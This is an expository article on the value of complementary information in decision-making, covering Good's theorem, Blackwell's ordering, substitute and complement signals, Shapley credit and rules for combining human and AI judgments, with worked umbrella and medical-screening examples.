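# Complementary information in decision-making: when a second source improves on an existing recommendation

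## Decision problems, signals and the best attainable payoff

Complementary information is information that can improve a decision beyond the best that an existing recommendation allows. The recommendation and the additional information can each come from a doctor, a statistical model, a language model or a chain of several. For example, a hospital with software that reads chest X-rays may have to decide whether to also use a radiologist's written report, and a firm may consider paying for a second AI system to review the output of the first.

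In the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians and economists developed a theory of the value of information, in which information is worth as much as it improves the expected result of a decision. Mostly since 2020, researchers on human-AI interaction have run experiments on whether a person and an AI system together decide better than either would alone. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse, but the theory gives the best attainable payoff, while the experiments record how far below it particular people ended up.

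### States, actions and signals

A decision problem consists of a state, a set of actions and a payoff. The state Y is a fact that affects the result but that the decision-maker does not know. The payoff U(d, y) is a number for each combination of an action d and a state y. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, illustrates this with an umbrella. The state is rain or no rain, and the actions are to carry the umbrella or to leave it at home. The payoff is −100 for going without it in the rain, −50 for carrying it on a dry day, and 0 for the other two combinations.

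Before any evidence comes in, the decision-maker holds a prior, the probability Pr(y) of each state. A signal is anything observed before the decision that may be correlated with the state, such as a cloudy sky or a falling barometer. Once the signal takes a particular value v, the prior gives way to a posterior:

Pr(y | v) = Pr(v, y) / Pr(v)

The numerator is the probability that this signal and this state occur together, and the denominator is the probability of the signal. (Guo and colleagues' printed formula has the probability of the state in the denominator. That is a slip: it yields the probability of the signal given the state, which is the wrong way round.)

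Another agent's judgment is a signal like any other. Guo and colleagues list human decisions and AI predictions alongside temperature and cloud cover, because any information an agent uses must eventually show up as variation in the agent's decisions. The judgment's value depends on how it varies with the state, regardless of what the agent meant by it. In *Economics of Information Systems*, Marschak (1969) similarly noted that a stockbroker's tip "stock will rise" has the same value whether it is labelled 1 or 2. A broker who is wrong four times in five about rises and falls is therefore as useful as one who is right four times in five, provided the client knows which kind the broker is.

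From here on, Z is the existing recommendation and S is the second source. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Y is whether a patient has cardiac dysfunction, Z is the probability that a computer-vision model assigns to it from the X-ray, and S is a set of findings in the radiologist's report, such as an enlarged heart outline. The clinician then chooses an action, such as ordering a biopsy.

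Treating a judgment as a signal has a limit, because a recommendation usually conveys less than the agent knows. A radiologist's yes-or-no answer, for example, does not show how confident the radiologist was. A second source can therefore add a good deal to the recommendation even if it contains nothing the radiologist didn't already know.

### The best attainable payoff

The central quantity in the theory is R, the expected payoff of someone who knows the prior, knows how often each signal accompanies each state, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. With nothing to go on, this person must pick one action for all occasions:

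R(no signal) = max over d of Σ_y Pr(y) U(d, y)

With the recommendation, the choice can differ from one value of Z to the next:

R(Z) = Σ_z Pr(z) · [max over d of Σ_y Pr(y | z) U(d, y)]

R(Z and S) has the same form, with a separate best action for every pair of values. The difference R(Z) − R(no signal) is the value of the information in Z. The complementary information value of S is

R(Z and S) − R(Z),

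the most that the second source can add to the recommendation. Guo and colleagues call it the "agent-complementary information value". The subtraction also works in the other direction: R(Z and S) − R(S) is what the recommendation adds to the second source, and the two differences are in general unequal.

R is a benchmark for a given decision problem, and it doesn't depend on whether people actually reason by Bayes's rule. Calculating it requires the joint probabilities of signals and states, which in practice an analyst has to estimate from recorded cases. R also leaves out the cost of consulting the source.

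### An umbrella and two forecasts

For the umbrella problem, Guo and colleagues give the payoffs but not the chance of rain, so this section assumes 0.3. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home loses 100p on average and carrying it loses 50(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/3, and carrying the umbrella is better when p is higher. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from NOAA, the United States government's weather and ocean agency, gives a similar rule, which is to act once the probability exceeds the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss. That ratio applies when protection costs the same in any weather. The umbrella is a burden only on dry days, so the threshold here is 50/(50 + 100).

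With no forecast, the chance of rain is 30%, just under the threshold for carrying the umbrella. The average daily payoff is −30 for leaving it at home and −35 for carrying it, so R(no signal) = −30.

Suppose the walker also sees a forecast Z that is right 80% of the time in either weather. Out of 100 days, 30 are wet, and Z forecasts rain on 24 of them. Z also forecasts rain on 14 of the 70 dry days. It therefore rains on 63% of the 38 days with a rain forecast, so the walker carries the umbrella on all 38 and doesn't need it on 14, which lowers the total payoff by 700. On the other 62 days the chance of rain is about 10%, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet on six of them, which lowers the total by another 600. The total payoff over 100 days is −1,300, so R(Z) = −13, and the forecast raises the payoff by 17 a day.

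A second source, S, is independent of the forecast Z given the weather, meaning that on wet days, and likewise on dry days, knowing whether Z was right does not change the odds that S is right. Suppose first that S is right 70% of the time. Used alone, it would raise the daily payoff from −30 to −19.5, a gain of 10.5, but used after the forecast it adds nothing.

This is because the walker makes the same decision as with Z alone, even when S disagrees. Z forecasts rain and S forecasts dry weather on 17 days in 100, and 7.2 of those are wet. Adding S lowers the chance of rain from 63% to 42%, a large shift, but 42% is still above a third, so the walker still takes the umbrella. When Z forecasts dry weather and S forecasts rain, the chance of rain rises from 10% to 20%, which is still below a third, so the walker still leaves the umbrella at home.

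The table gives the chance of rain and the best action after each pair of forecasts, at three accuracy levels for S. The lower rows give the payoffs.

| | S right 70% | S right 80% | S right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecast rain | 80%, carry | 87%, carry | 94%, carry |
| Z rain, S dry | 42%, carry | 30%, leave | 16%, leave |
| Z dry, S rain | 20%, leave | 30%, leave | 49%, carry |
| Both forecast dry | 4%, leave | 3%, leave | 1%, leave |
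| Value of S on its own | 10.5 | 17 | 23.5 |
| R(Z and S) | −13 | −12.2 | −6.5 |
| What S adds to Z | 0 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| What Z adds to S | 6.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

At 80% accuracy, S can override a rain forecast from Z. This happens on 16 days in 100, and the total loss on those days is 480 without the umbrella, compared with 560 with it. The difference of 80, averaged over 100 days, accounts for the full gain of 0.8, which is small for a source as accurate as Z. At 90% accuracy, S overrides Z whether Z forecasts rain or dry weather. The walker then does best to follow S every day, so Z adds nothing even though it is still right 80% of the time.

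By the same arithmetic, S can overturn a rain forecast only if its accuracy exceeds 24/31, about 77%. Below that, it adds nothing to Z. Above 14/17, about 82%, S can also overturn a dry forecast, and Z is no longer useful. So in this problem, using both sources is better than using either alone only when S's accuracy falls between these thresholds, a range of about five percentage points.

Marschak called a source that carries information but has no value a "useless" inquiry. His formula for problems with two actions gives the payoff from S alone as −65(1 − p), where p is now the accuracy of S, once p exceeds 35/65, or about 54%. A source that is right 52% of the time does shift the odds of rain, but the walker should still ignore it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms gives the general condition that free information strictly increases expected payoff if it has any probability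 of affecting the decision. If it cannot affect the decision, the gain is zero.

Guo and colleagues give two possible causes of a small complementary information value: the signal has little bearing on the problem, or the agent has already used it or something equivalent. The 70% source shows a third cause. It is worth 10.5 by itself and is related to Z only because both depend on the weather, but it adds no value because the evidence already in hand is too strong for it to reverse.

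A source's complementary value depends on the payoffs, so the same source can become useful when the payoffs change. Someone who scores one point for each correct weather call should call "rain" only when the chance of rain is above one half. When Z forecasts rain and S forecasts dry, the chance of rain is 42%, so the right call is "dry". With both sources, this person is right 82.6% of the time, against 80% with Z alone.

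*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in decision analysis, distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from its buying price, the most that one should pay for it. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, the two measures rank sources in the same order. If the umbrella points are money, the measures are also equal, so the walker should pay up to 17 a day for the first forecast and then at most 0.8 for a second one of the same quality.

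### What an agent earns and what it could earn

R(Z) is the best payoff anyone could get from the recommendation. The agent who made it, or the person who follows it, may get much less.

Suppose the 80% forecaster publishes probabilities that are far too low: 30% on days when it rains 63% of the time, and 5% on days when it rains 10% of the time. These figures are not calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often it rains. A walker who takes them at face value never sees a number above one third, so never carries the umbrella and earns −30, the same as with no forecast. Yet the two figures still separate wet days from dry ones as well as before. A walker who had kept a record of forecasts and rain would take the umbrella on every "30%" day and earn −13. With the 90% source as well, the best attainable payoff is −6.5.

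In this example, actual earnings are −30, R(Z) is −13 and R(Z and S) is −6.5. Better use of the forecast alone would raise earnings from −30 to −13. The remaining gain of 6.5 is the complementary information value of S. Comparing −30 directly with −6.5 would credit S with the full gain of 23.5 points, although 17 of them were available from the first forecast.

### Complementarity and augmentation

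The quantities written with R describe what information makes possible, while complementarity and augmentation describe what a team achieved. A team shows complementarity when it performs better than its best member working alone. Augmentation is the weaker outcome in which a person performs better with AI advice than without it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) urged designers of AI explanations to aim for complementarity in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They pointed out that many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved team performance, but that the AI in those studies was significantly more accurate than both the person and the team.

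Papers use different names for these outcomes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the stronger outcome "human-AI synergy" and the weaker one "human augmentation". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define synergy by two inequalities that must both hold. The final decision must be correct more often than the person's own judgment, and more often than the AI system's. They call the first inequality alone human augmentation and the second alone AI augmentation. The second matters wherever the AI system could do the job unaided. Some papers use the term for the stronger outcome to describe the weaker one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says complementarity is "always achieved" by a person who uses AI advice optimally, but it compares the result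 only with the person working alone.

In the umbrella problem, augmentation is possible but complementarity is not. Let Z be an AI forecast that is right 80% of the time and S the walker's own reading of the sky, which is right 70% of the time. The walker earns −19.5 alone and −13 by following the forecast every day, an augmentation of 6.5 points. Because R(Z and S) is also −13, no training, explanation or display could produce complementarity. Its absence in a study of this problem would therefore not show that the walker had done anything wrong.

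Now suppose the walker is also right 80% of the time. R(Z and S) rises to −12.2, so complementarity is possible. But a cautious walker who takes the umbrella whenever either source points to rain earns −13.8, which is worse than using either source alone, despite the complementary information. The realised gain equals the value of the added information only when a person makes the best possible use of both sources, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* sets out. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the payoff of an ideally rational agent to measure the potential for complementary performance, and treats how close a real pair comes to it as a separate question.

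Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to diagnose such a shortfall. They consider a person who sees her own first judgment and an AI system's recommendation and must follow one of them. Their floor is the payoff from always following the better of the two, which is higher than R(no signal). Their ceiling is the payoff from choosing between them optimally case by case. They divide the gap between the ceiling and the person's actual payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI system too often or too seldom when the two disagree, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

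The cautious walker is a pure example of discrimination loss. The floor is −13 and the ceiling is −12.2. When the two forecasts disagree, the best policy is to follow whichever one predicts dry weather, which is the AI forecast half the time. The cautious walker also follows the AI forecast in half of these cases, but always when it predicts rain. The walker therefore relies on the AI at exactly the right rate but still loses 1.6 points a day, and a researcher who measured only how often people followed the advice would miss this loss.

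The choice of payoff affects how a team is judged as much as it affects the value of a source. Campagner and colleagues score decisions by accuracy, which is common in experiments. If the walker who is right 70% of the time carries the umbrella only when both sources point to rain, the pair is correct on 82.6% of days. That is better than the AI forecast's 80% and the walker's own 70%, so the pair satisfies both of their inequalities. But its payoff is −15.3, which is worse than the −13 from following the forecast alone. The pair makes fewer mistakes overall but more often leaves the walker in the rain without an umbrella, which is the mistake with the larger loss.

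Most formal work on complementarity concerns one person and one AI system, according to *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), though R itself takes any number of signals from any kind of agent. A common formal test of complementarity, stated by Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, gives only a yes-or-no result. A team passes if its error on a set of cases is smaller than either member's error. They object that the test can be applied only after the true states are known, so nobody can use it to decide whom to trust on the case at hand. A poor team can also pass if it is slightly better than its members. And the test doesn't measure the size of the gain or the effort spent on it. Two independent 80% forecasts, perfectly combined, pass with a gain of 0.8 points a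 day. If the time and trouble of looking up the second forecast take one point off the walker's payoff, the walker does better not to look it up.

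## What decision theory proves about a second source

In the umbrella problem, a second forecast sometimes added nothing, but it never lowered the best attainable payoff. The same is true of a free second source in any decision problem. This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces several earlier versions. Frank Ramsey sketched one in a two-page manuscript in the 1920s, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Savage (1954) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) also discussed the value of observations in their books on statistical decisions.

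Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from everything known about the race, including the jockey. If a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, and the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with the second figure as with the first.

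### Why free information cannot hurt

Take one particular recommendation z. For each action d and each possible report s from the second source, let

f(d, s) = Σ_y Pr(y, s | z) U(d, y).

This is the part of action d's expected payoff that comes from cases in which the source reports s. Someone who ignores the source must choose one action for all of these cases, and gets

max over d of Σ_s f(d, s).

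Someone who consults the source can choose again for each report, and gets

Σ_s [max over d of f(d, s)].

The second person could always copy the first person's action, so the second amount is at least as large as the first. Averaging over all recommendations gives R(Z and S) ≥ R(Z).

The gain is strictly positive exactly when, for at least one recommendation that can occur, no single action stays optimal whatever the second source reports. (Torsell's wording has the gain vanish only if the whole set of best actions is the same for every report. In fact one shared best action is enough.)

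*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of the condition. A disease affects 0.1% of people. Two tests each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their errors are independent given the patient's condition. Of 100,000 people, 100 are sick. The first test, Z, flags 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. Both tests flag 49 of the sick and about 10 of the healthy, so two positives mean an 83.1% chance.

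Suppose that treating a sick person earns one point, treating a healthy person loses one, and leaving someone untreated scores zero. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%. After a negative first test, that chance is only about 2% even if the second test, S, is positive, so the doctor treats nobody and S has no value. After a positive first test, the doctor should treat only if S is also positive. Per 100,000 people, this means treating 49 sick people and 10 healthy ones, a gain of 39 points, all from the 1,069 people whom the first test flagged.

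*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a shorter proof that makes it easier to see where the gain comes from. Let G(p) be the best expected payoff when the chance of disease is p. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and G follows whichever line is highest. Here G is flat at zero up to 50% and then climbs. A curve built this way is convex, meaning it can only bend upwards. Evidence moves p up or down, but the average of its possible new values is the old value. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of several points on a convex curve is at least the curve's height at their average p.

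In this problem, a source has value only if it can move the probability p past the threshold where the best decision changes. One test alone moves p from 0.1% to either 0.03% or 6.5%. Neither result crosses the threshold, so the test alone doesn't improve the decision.

### What the proof takes for granted

The principle requires the second source to be free. Wheeler calls it a piece of Bayesian lore and gives the usual reply to supposed counterexamples, which is that they involve a hidden cost of learning.

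Looking must also not change the state or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. A biopsy that can injure the patient raises the same problem.

The definition of R also includes a more demanding assumption, that the decision-maker knows the joint distribution of the state and both sources, including which source to believe when they disagree. Good's theorem guarantees a gain only as judged by the decision-maker's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, a second source can reduce what she actually earns, for example when she double-counts evidence the sources share.

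The decision-maker must also expect to update by Bayes's rule and then take the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of the experimental result, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst action. Neither has reason to want the information. The learning can be much vaguer than Bayes's rule suggests, though. Skyrms builds on work by Paul Graves to show that the theorem still holds for a change of mind that nobody could put into words, as long as the decision-maker trusts it in advance. For example, if she supposes that her later probability of rain will be 60%, her present probability of rain under that supposition must also be 60%.

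The proof also assumes that consulting S doesn't change the joint distribution, which rules out sources that respond strategically. A radiologist who hears that a colleague will check every film may read less carefully, which would lower R(Z). Cheng and Börgers (2024) avoid part of this problem in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* by assuming that the two experts report their private information truthfully.

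Good's proof relies on Savage's theory, in which the choice of an action does not change the probabilities of the states. Evidential decision theory instead ranks actions by how good an outcome one should expect given that one takes them, and it can recommend declining free information. In Newcomb's problem, a tester with a good record of predictions has put $1 million in an opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box. If she predicted that the player would also take a transparent box containing $1,000, she left the opaque box empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the tester offers a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. Whatever the player sees, taking both boxes will then look better by $1,000, so a player who looks will take both. Agreeing to look is therefore evidence that the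 opaque box is empty, and the theory recommends declining.

### Perfect information and the price of a second source

No source can do better than reveal the state. The payoff from knowing it is

R(Y) = Σ_y Pr(y) · [max over d of U(d, y)],

and R(Y) − R(no signal) is the value of perfect information. Ronald Howard, in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, worked through such values for a company bidding on a contract. For someone who already has a recommendation, the ceiling is R(Y) − R(Z). This is useful because it requires no knowledge of S at all: if the second source costs more than the ceiling, there is no need to study its accuracy.

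In the screening example, perfect information would earn 100 points per 100,000 people, one for each sick person. The first test alone earns nothing, so a second source could add at most 100 points, and the second test adds 39.

Whether 39 points justify the cost depends on when the hospital orders the test. Giving S to all 100,000 people is worthwhile only if each test costs less than 0.0004 points. If the hospital instead waits for the first result and retests only the 1,069 people with a positive one, it still gets the full 39 points, and the break-even cost rises to 0.036 points per test, more than ninety times as much. By the same reasoning, any further source is worth at most 70/1,069, or about 0.065 points, per person after a positive first test and 0.0003 after a negative one.

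The complementary information value is an average over recommendations, so a source with a small average can still be worth buying after a few particular recommendations.

### Better alone, worse as a supplement

A buyer who must choose between two second sources might simply take the better one. *Better* has a strict meaning here, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if it gives at least as high a best attainable payoff in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when the other signal is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means passing the signal through noise that does not depend on the state:

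Pr(s′ | y) = Σ_s β(s′ | s) Pr(s | y),

where β(s′ | s) is the chance of replacing report s with report s′. One direction of the proof is easy. Anyone who has S can add the noise and then do whatever a person with S′ would do, so S′ can't be worth more. The harder direction is that whenever S′ is not a garbling of S, there is some decision problem in which S′ earns more.

For example, suppose two radiologists each err as often on sick patients as on healthy ones, and A is right 90% of the time and B 85%. Reversing one in sixteen of A's answers at random produces a source that is right 85% of the time, the same accuracy as B, so A is more informative in Blackwell's sense. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, which is whether one source produces posteriors that are more spread out than the other's.

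*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. One of its exercises has three equally likely states and two possible payoffs. Under the first payoff, the person needs to tell the first state from the other two, and under the second, she needs to tell the second state from the other two. A signal that identifies only the first state is perfect under the first payoff and useless under the second, and the reverse is true of a signal that identifies only the second state.

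Even when Blackwell's order can rank two sources, it compares them as if each were used alone. A hospital that already has a recommendation needs to compare how much each source would add to it. Suppose that half of the hospital's patients are sick and that its software, Z, is right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. A wrong diagnosis loses 10 points, referring the patient for a definitive test loses 2, and a correct diagnosis loses none. Out of 100 patients, the software misdiagnoses 15. Reader A misdiagnoses 10 of those 15, and Reader B misdiagnoses 15 others.

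| Best attainable payoff per patient | No reader | Reader A | Reader B | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| With the software | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Reader A is worth more than reader B alone (1.0 versus 0.5) but less when added to the software (0.5 versus 0.9). Reader B and the software agree on 70 patients and are always right about them. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that is wrong, so the hospital refers those 30 patients, losing 60 points. Reader A corrects five of the software's mistakes but agrees with the other ten, so the hospital can't tell which patients to refer for those ten.

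Without the option of referral, the more accurate reader ranks higher again. If the hospital counted only correct diagnoses, it would reach 90% with reader A and 85% with reader B.

Cheng and Börgers study this kind of effect by holding each expert's accuracy fixed and varying how the experts' signals are related. Experts who disagree more can then provide more information. If reader B were a copy of the software, with the same 85% accuracy, the payoff would stay at −1.5. If the two erred independently, it would be about −0.74. With no shared mistakes, it is −0.6.

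*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the exact condition under which one signal is better than another whatever else the buyer knows. Under this condition, called "reveal-or-refine", each possible report of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine what the other signal's report would have been. A radiologist's full write-up meets this condition when compared with its own one-line summary, since anyone with the write-up can work out the summary. Reader A does not meet it when compared with reader B, because a diagnosis of "sick" from reader A neither settles whether the patient is sick nor determines reader B's diagnosis.

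When the condition fails, some third source will reverse the ranking. For the two readers, one such source is a record of whether reader B was right about each patient. Combined with reader B's diagnosis, the record always identifies the patient's state, but combined with reader A's, it still leaves ten mistakes in 100.

Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, extend the result to information that arrives over time. Their example is a choice between two newspaper subscriptions for someone who also gets calls from relatives and watches cable news. One newspaper is better for every such reader only if it meets the reveal-or-refine condition in every period.

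They also adapt an example in which it is better to consult the weaker source first. The choice is between left and right, and right is better only if both sources point that way. One source is right three-quarters of the time and the other two-thirds, and waiting for a second opinion slightly reduces utility. If the first source reports "left", the search ends. Given the prior in the example, the weaker source reports "left" 40% of the time and the stronger one 35%. The final choice is the same in either order, but starting with the weaker source means waiting for a second opinion less often.

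Reveal-or-refine is a demanding condition for a hospital's suppliers to meet, and a hospital with one particular recommendation only needs to know which source adds more to it. The hospital's payoffs may be uncertain, since doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for different patients. For yes-or-no states, Guo and colleagues reduce the comparison to a family of simple payoffs, each with one threshold probability at which the best action changes. If S adds at least as much to Z as S′ does at every threshold between 0 and 1, it does so for every payoff. Neither reader passes this test against the other, because reader A adds more at a threshold of 50% and reader B adds more in the problem with referrals.

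### Substitutes and complements

The software and reader B are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, while the software and reader A are worth less. Economists call the first pair complements and the second substitutes, as they would with goods. Two sources are substitutes in a given decision problem if

R(Z and S) − R(Z) ≤ R(S) − R(no signal),

so that S adds no more to the recommendation than it is worth by itself. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way. Swapping Z and S gives the same condition, so the relation is mutual even when the two sources add different amounts. Complementary information value is a separate idea: substitutes can have plenty of it, as reader A does.

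Chen and Waggoner give weather examples of substitutes and complements. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes, since each is less useful once you have the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements. Neither alone is much help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together, because the air is then humid.

The extreme case of complements is the exclusive-or. Let Z and S be two independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the state be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The payoff is one point for naming the state correctly. Either signal alone leaves the state at even odds, but the two together determine it, so R(no signal), R(Z) and R(S) are all ½, while R(Z and S) is 1. A hospital that tested candidate sources one at a time, and kept only those accurate on their own, would discard both sources in a pair like this.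 Guo and colleagues use the same example but did not observe such complementary pairs in the human-AI tasks they analysed.

The two screening tests come close to this without being contrived. Each is worth nothing alone, but together they earn 39 points. This complementarity depends on the payoffs. If treating a sick person earns 99 points instead of one, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1%, and the two tests become substitutes.

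| Points per 100,000 people | Treating a sick person earns 1 | Treating a sick person earns 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease needed to treat | 50% | 1% |
| Value of either test alone | 0 | 5,931 |
| Value of both tests | 39 | 7,021 |
| What the second test adds | 39 | 1,090 |
| Relation | complements | substitutes |

With the lower threshold, one positive result is enough to justify treatment. The second test detects another 21 sick people, but using it also means treating 989 more healthy ones.

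Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) looked for pairs of signals that satisfy the inequality in every decision problem, so that their classification would not depend on payoffs. They reduced the question to a Blackwell comparison of two other signals, which can be thought of as lotteries. A fair coin flip determines whether the person sees Z or S in the first lottery, and whether she sees both or neither in the second. Z and S are substitutes in every problem exactly when the first lottery is at least as informative as the second. Chen and Waggoner show that very few signals meet this condition, so they define the terms for one decision problem at a time.

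Two sources can also be substitutes in one part of what they reveal and complements in another. In another of their examples, the state consists of two random bits, and the person earns points for naming each correctly. Both sources reveal the first bit. Each source also holds one of two values whose exclusive-or is the second bit, so the person needs both sources to work it out. If the first bit is worth two points and the second one point, either source alone adds 1.0 to the expected score and the other then adds 0.5, so they are substitutes. If the points are swapped, either source alone adds 0.5 and the other then adds 1.0, so they are complements. A recommendation that passes on only part of what an agent knows can therefore be a substitute for S even if the agent's full knowledge would complement S.

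*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that the value an AI signal adds to a person's information, divided by the signal's value alone, can be zero or any positive number. A higher benchmark score therefore does not show how much more a system would add to its users' information, since the system may have improved only at what they already knew.

Whether sources are substitutes or complements affects how well an efficient algorithm can choose among many of them on a limited budget. Chen and Waggoner show that if the sources are substitutes, efficient algorithms can guarantee about 63% of the best value the budget allows. If they are complements, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive share of that value, because sources that look worthless individually may be valuable in some untried combination.

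Whether pieces of information are substitutes or complements also affects when people share them. In Chen and Waggoner's model of a prediction market, traders earn money by improving a public forecast. Traders with substitutes hurry to reveal what they know before others make it redundant, while traders with complements wait as long as they can because their information becomes more valuable once others have revealed theirs.

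### Dividing the credit among several sources

With several sources, the amount that each one adds depends on which came first. In the exclusive-or problem, whichever coin comes second gets all the credit. Guo and colleagues deal with this by using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a coalition. It averages a source's added value over every order in which the sources could arrive. For n sources supplementing Z, the credit of source i is

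φ(i) = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [R(Z and T and i) − R(Z and T)],

where T runs over all sets of the other sources and |T| is the number of sources in T. The credits always add up to the total gain. Without any prior recommendation, each coin in the exclusive-or problem gets ¼, half of the total gain of ½.

For the hospital with the software, the two readers together raise the payoff from −1.5 to −0.5. Reader A adds 0.5 if she comes first and 0.1 if she comes after reader B, so her credit is the average, 0.3. Reader B adds 0.9 if first and 0.5 if second, for a credit of 0.7, more than twice reader A's, even though reader A is more accurate.

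The number of sets T doubles with every additional source, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Guo and colleagues propose a greedy method that repeatedly adds the source with the largest immediate gain and credits it with that gain. They state that the resulting order matches the Shapley order when the sources are substitutes, but an exact copy of reader B is a counterexample. The greedy method ranks reader B first, reader A second and the copy last, with a credit of zero. The Shapley value is 0.38 each for reader B and the copy, and 0.23 for reader A.

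Shapley credit is also a poor guide to what to pay. The hospital could drop either reader B or the copy without losing anything, though each has a credit of 0.38. If the hospital has only the two original readers and reader A charges 0.2 points per patient, dropping her would save 0.2 and lower the payoff by only 0.1, even though her credit of 0.3 exceeds her fee.

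## Rules for combining two judgments, and their limits

R(Z and S) is the payoff of someone who knows how both sources relate to the state. A hospital that has just installed diagnostic software doesn't know that yet. For each patient it gets one output from the software and one from a radiologist, and it needs a combination rule, a fixed procedure that turns the two into one decision. It might average the two probabilities or follow the more confident of the two judgments.

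Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither rule is safe. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that 80% of the patients to whom either gives an 80% chance of disease are sick. The score is the share of correct diagnoses, and each party working alone diagnoses disease when its own probability is above 50%. Suppose a deterministic rule is never less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the patients are like. By the theorem, that rule must always adopt the same party's diagnosis, except possibly when another party is completely certain. (At exactly 50% that party has no diagnosis of its own, and the rule must give one fixed answer.)

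### One pair of forecasts, two hospitals

The proof works by constructing populations in which a given rule fails. The two hospitals below are constructed the same way. In each row, the software gives the first forecast for half the patients and the radiologist gives it for the other half.

| Hospital | Patients | Two forecasts of disease | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 40% and 80% | all healthy |
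| North | 4 | 40% and 100% | all sick |
| North | 24 | 80% and 100% | all sick |
| South | 8 | 40% and 80% | all sick |
| South | 12 | 40% and 0% | all healthy |
| South | 2 | 80% and 0% | all healthy |

At North, each party gives a 40% probability of disease to five patients, of whom two are sick; 80% to 15 patients, of whom 12 are sick; and 100% to 14 patients, who are all sick. Both parties are therefore calibrated, and each is right about 29 of the 34 patients. When one party says 40% and the other 80%, averaging the two gives 60%, so six healthy patients are diagnosed as sick and only 28 diagnoses are right. Following the more confident party gives the same result, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

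At South, each party is right about 17 of 22 patients, and the averaging rule is right about all of them. A rule that classified every 40/80 patient as healthy would be perfect at North but right about only 14 patients at South. The rule can't use the hospital as an input. To avoid being less accurate than both parties at one of the hospitals, its answer must depend on which party gave the 80%, which amounts to following the same party each time.

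The general proof extends this to every pair of forecasts. Suppose a rule sometimes overrules the software and sometimes the radiologist. For each kind of overruling, Peng and colleagues construct a population in which the rule's answer is wrong, adding patients for whom one forecast is certain so that both forecasts stay calibrated. In that population, the overruled forecast outperforms the rule, and the other does at least as well as the rule. Pooling the two populations produces one in which both forecasts outperform the rule.

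This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never hurts. R(Z and S) is 34 out of 34 at North and 22 out of 22 at South, because anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes would know what a 40/80 pair means at that hospital. Good's decision-maker can choose a different action at each hospital, while Peng and colleagues require one rule that works at both.

Calibration is too weak for the task because it concerns each party separately. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) defines a stronger property, cross-calibration, which requires a party's probabilities to be correct within each group of cases that receive the same forecast from the other party. The 80% forecast at North doesn't meet this requirement. It is correct for the 15 patients taken together, but none of the three to whom the other party gives 40% is sick.

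The result also depends on the score used. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is safe under squared error, where the penalty for a forecast p is (1 − p)² if the patient is sick and p² if not. This penalty is convex, so the average forecast's penalty never exceeds the average of the two penalties. At North, each party has a mean squared error of 0.106, and the averaged forecast has 0.081. Averaging there thus produces better probabilities than either party but worse diagnoses. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance. A hospital that tossed a coin to decide whom to follow would get the average of the two accuracies, which is never below the worse party's or above the better party's.

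### Certainty, independence and experience

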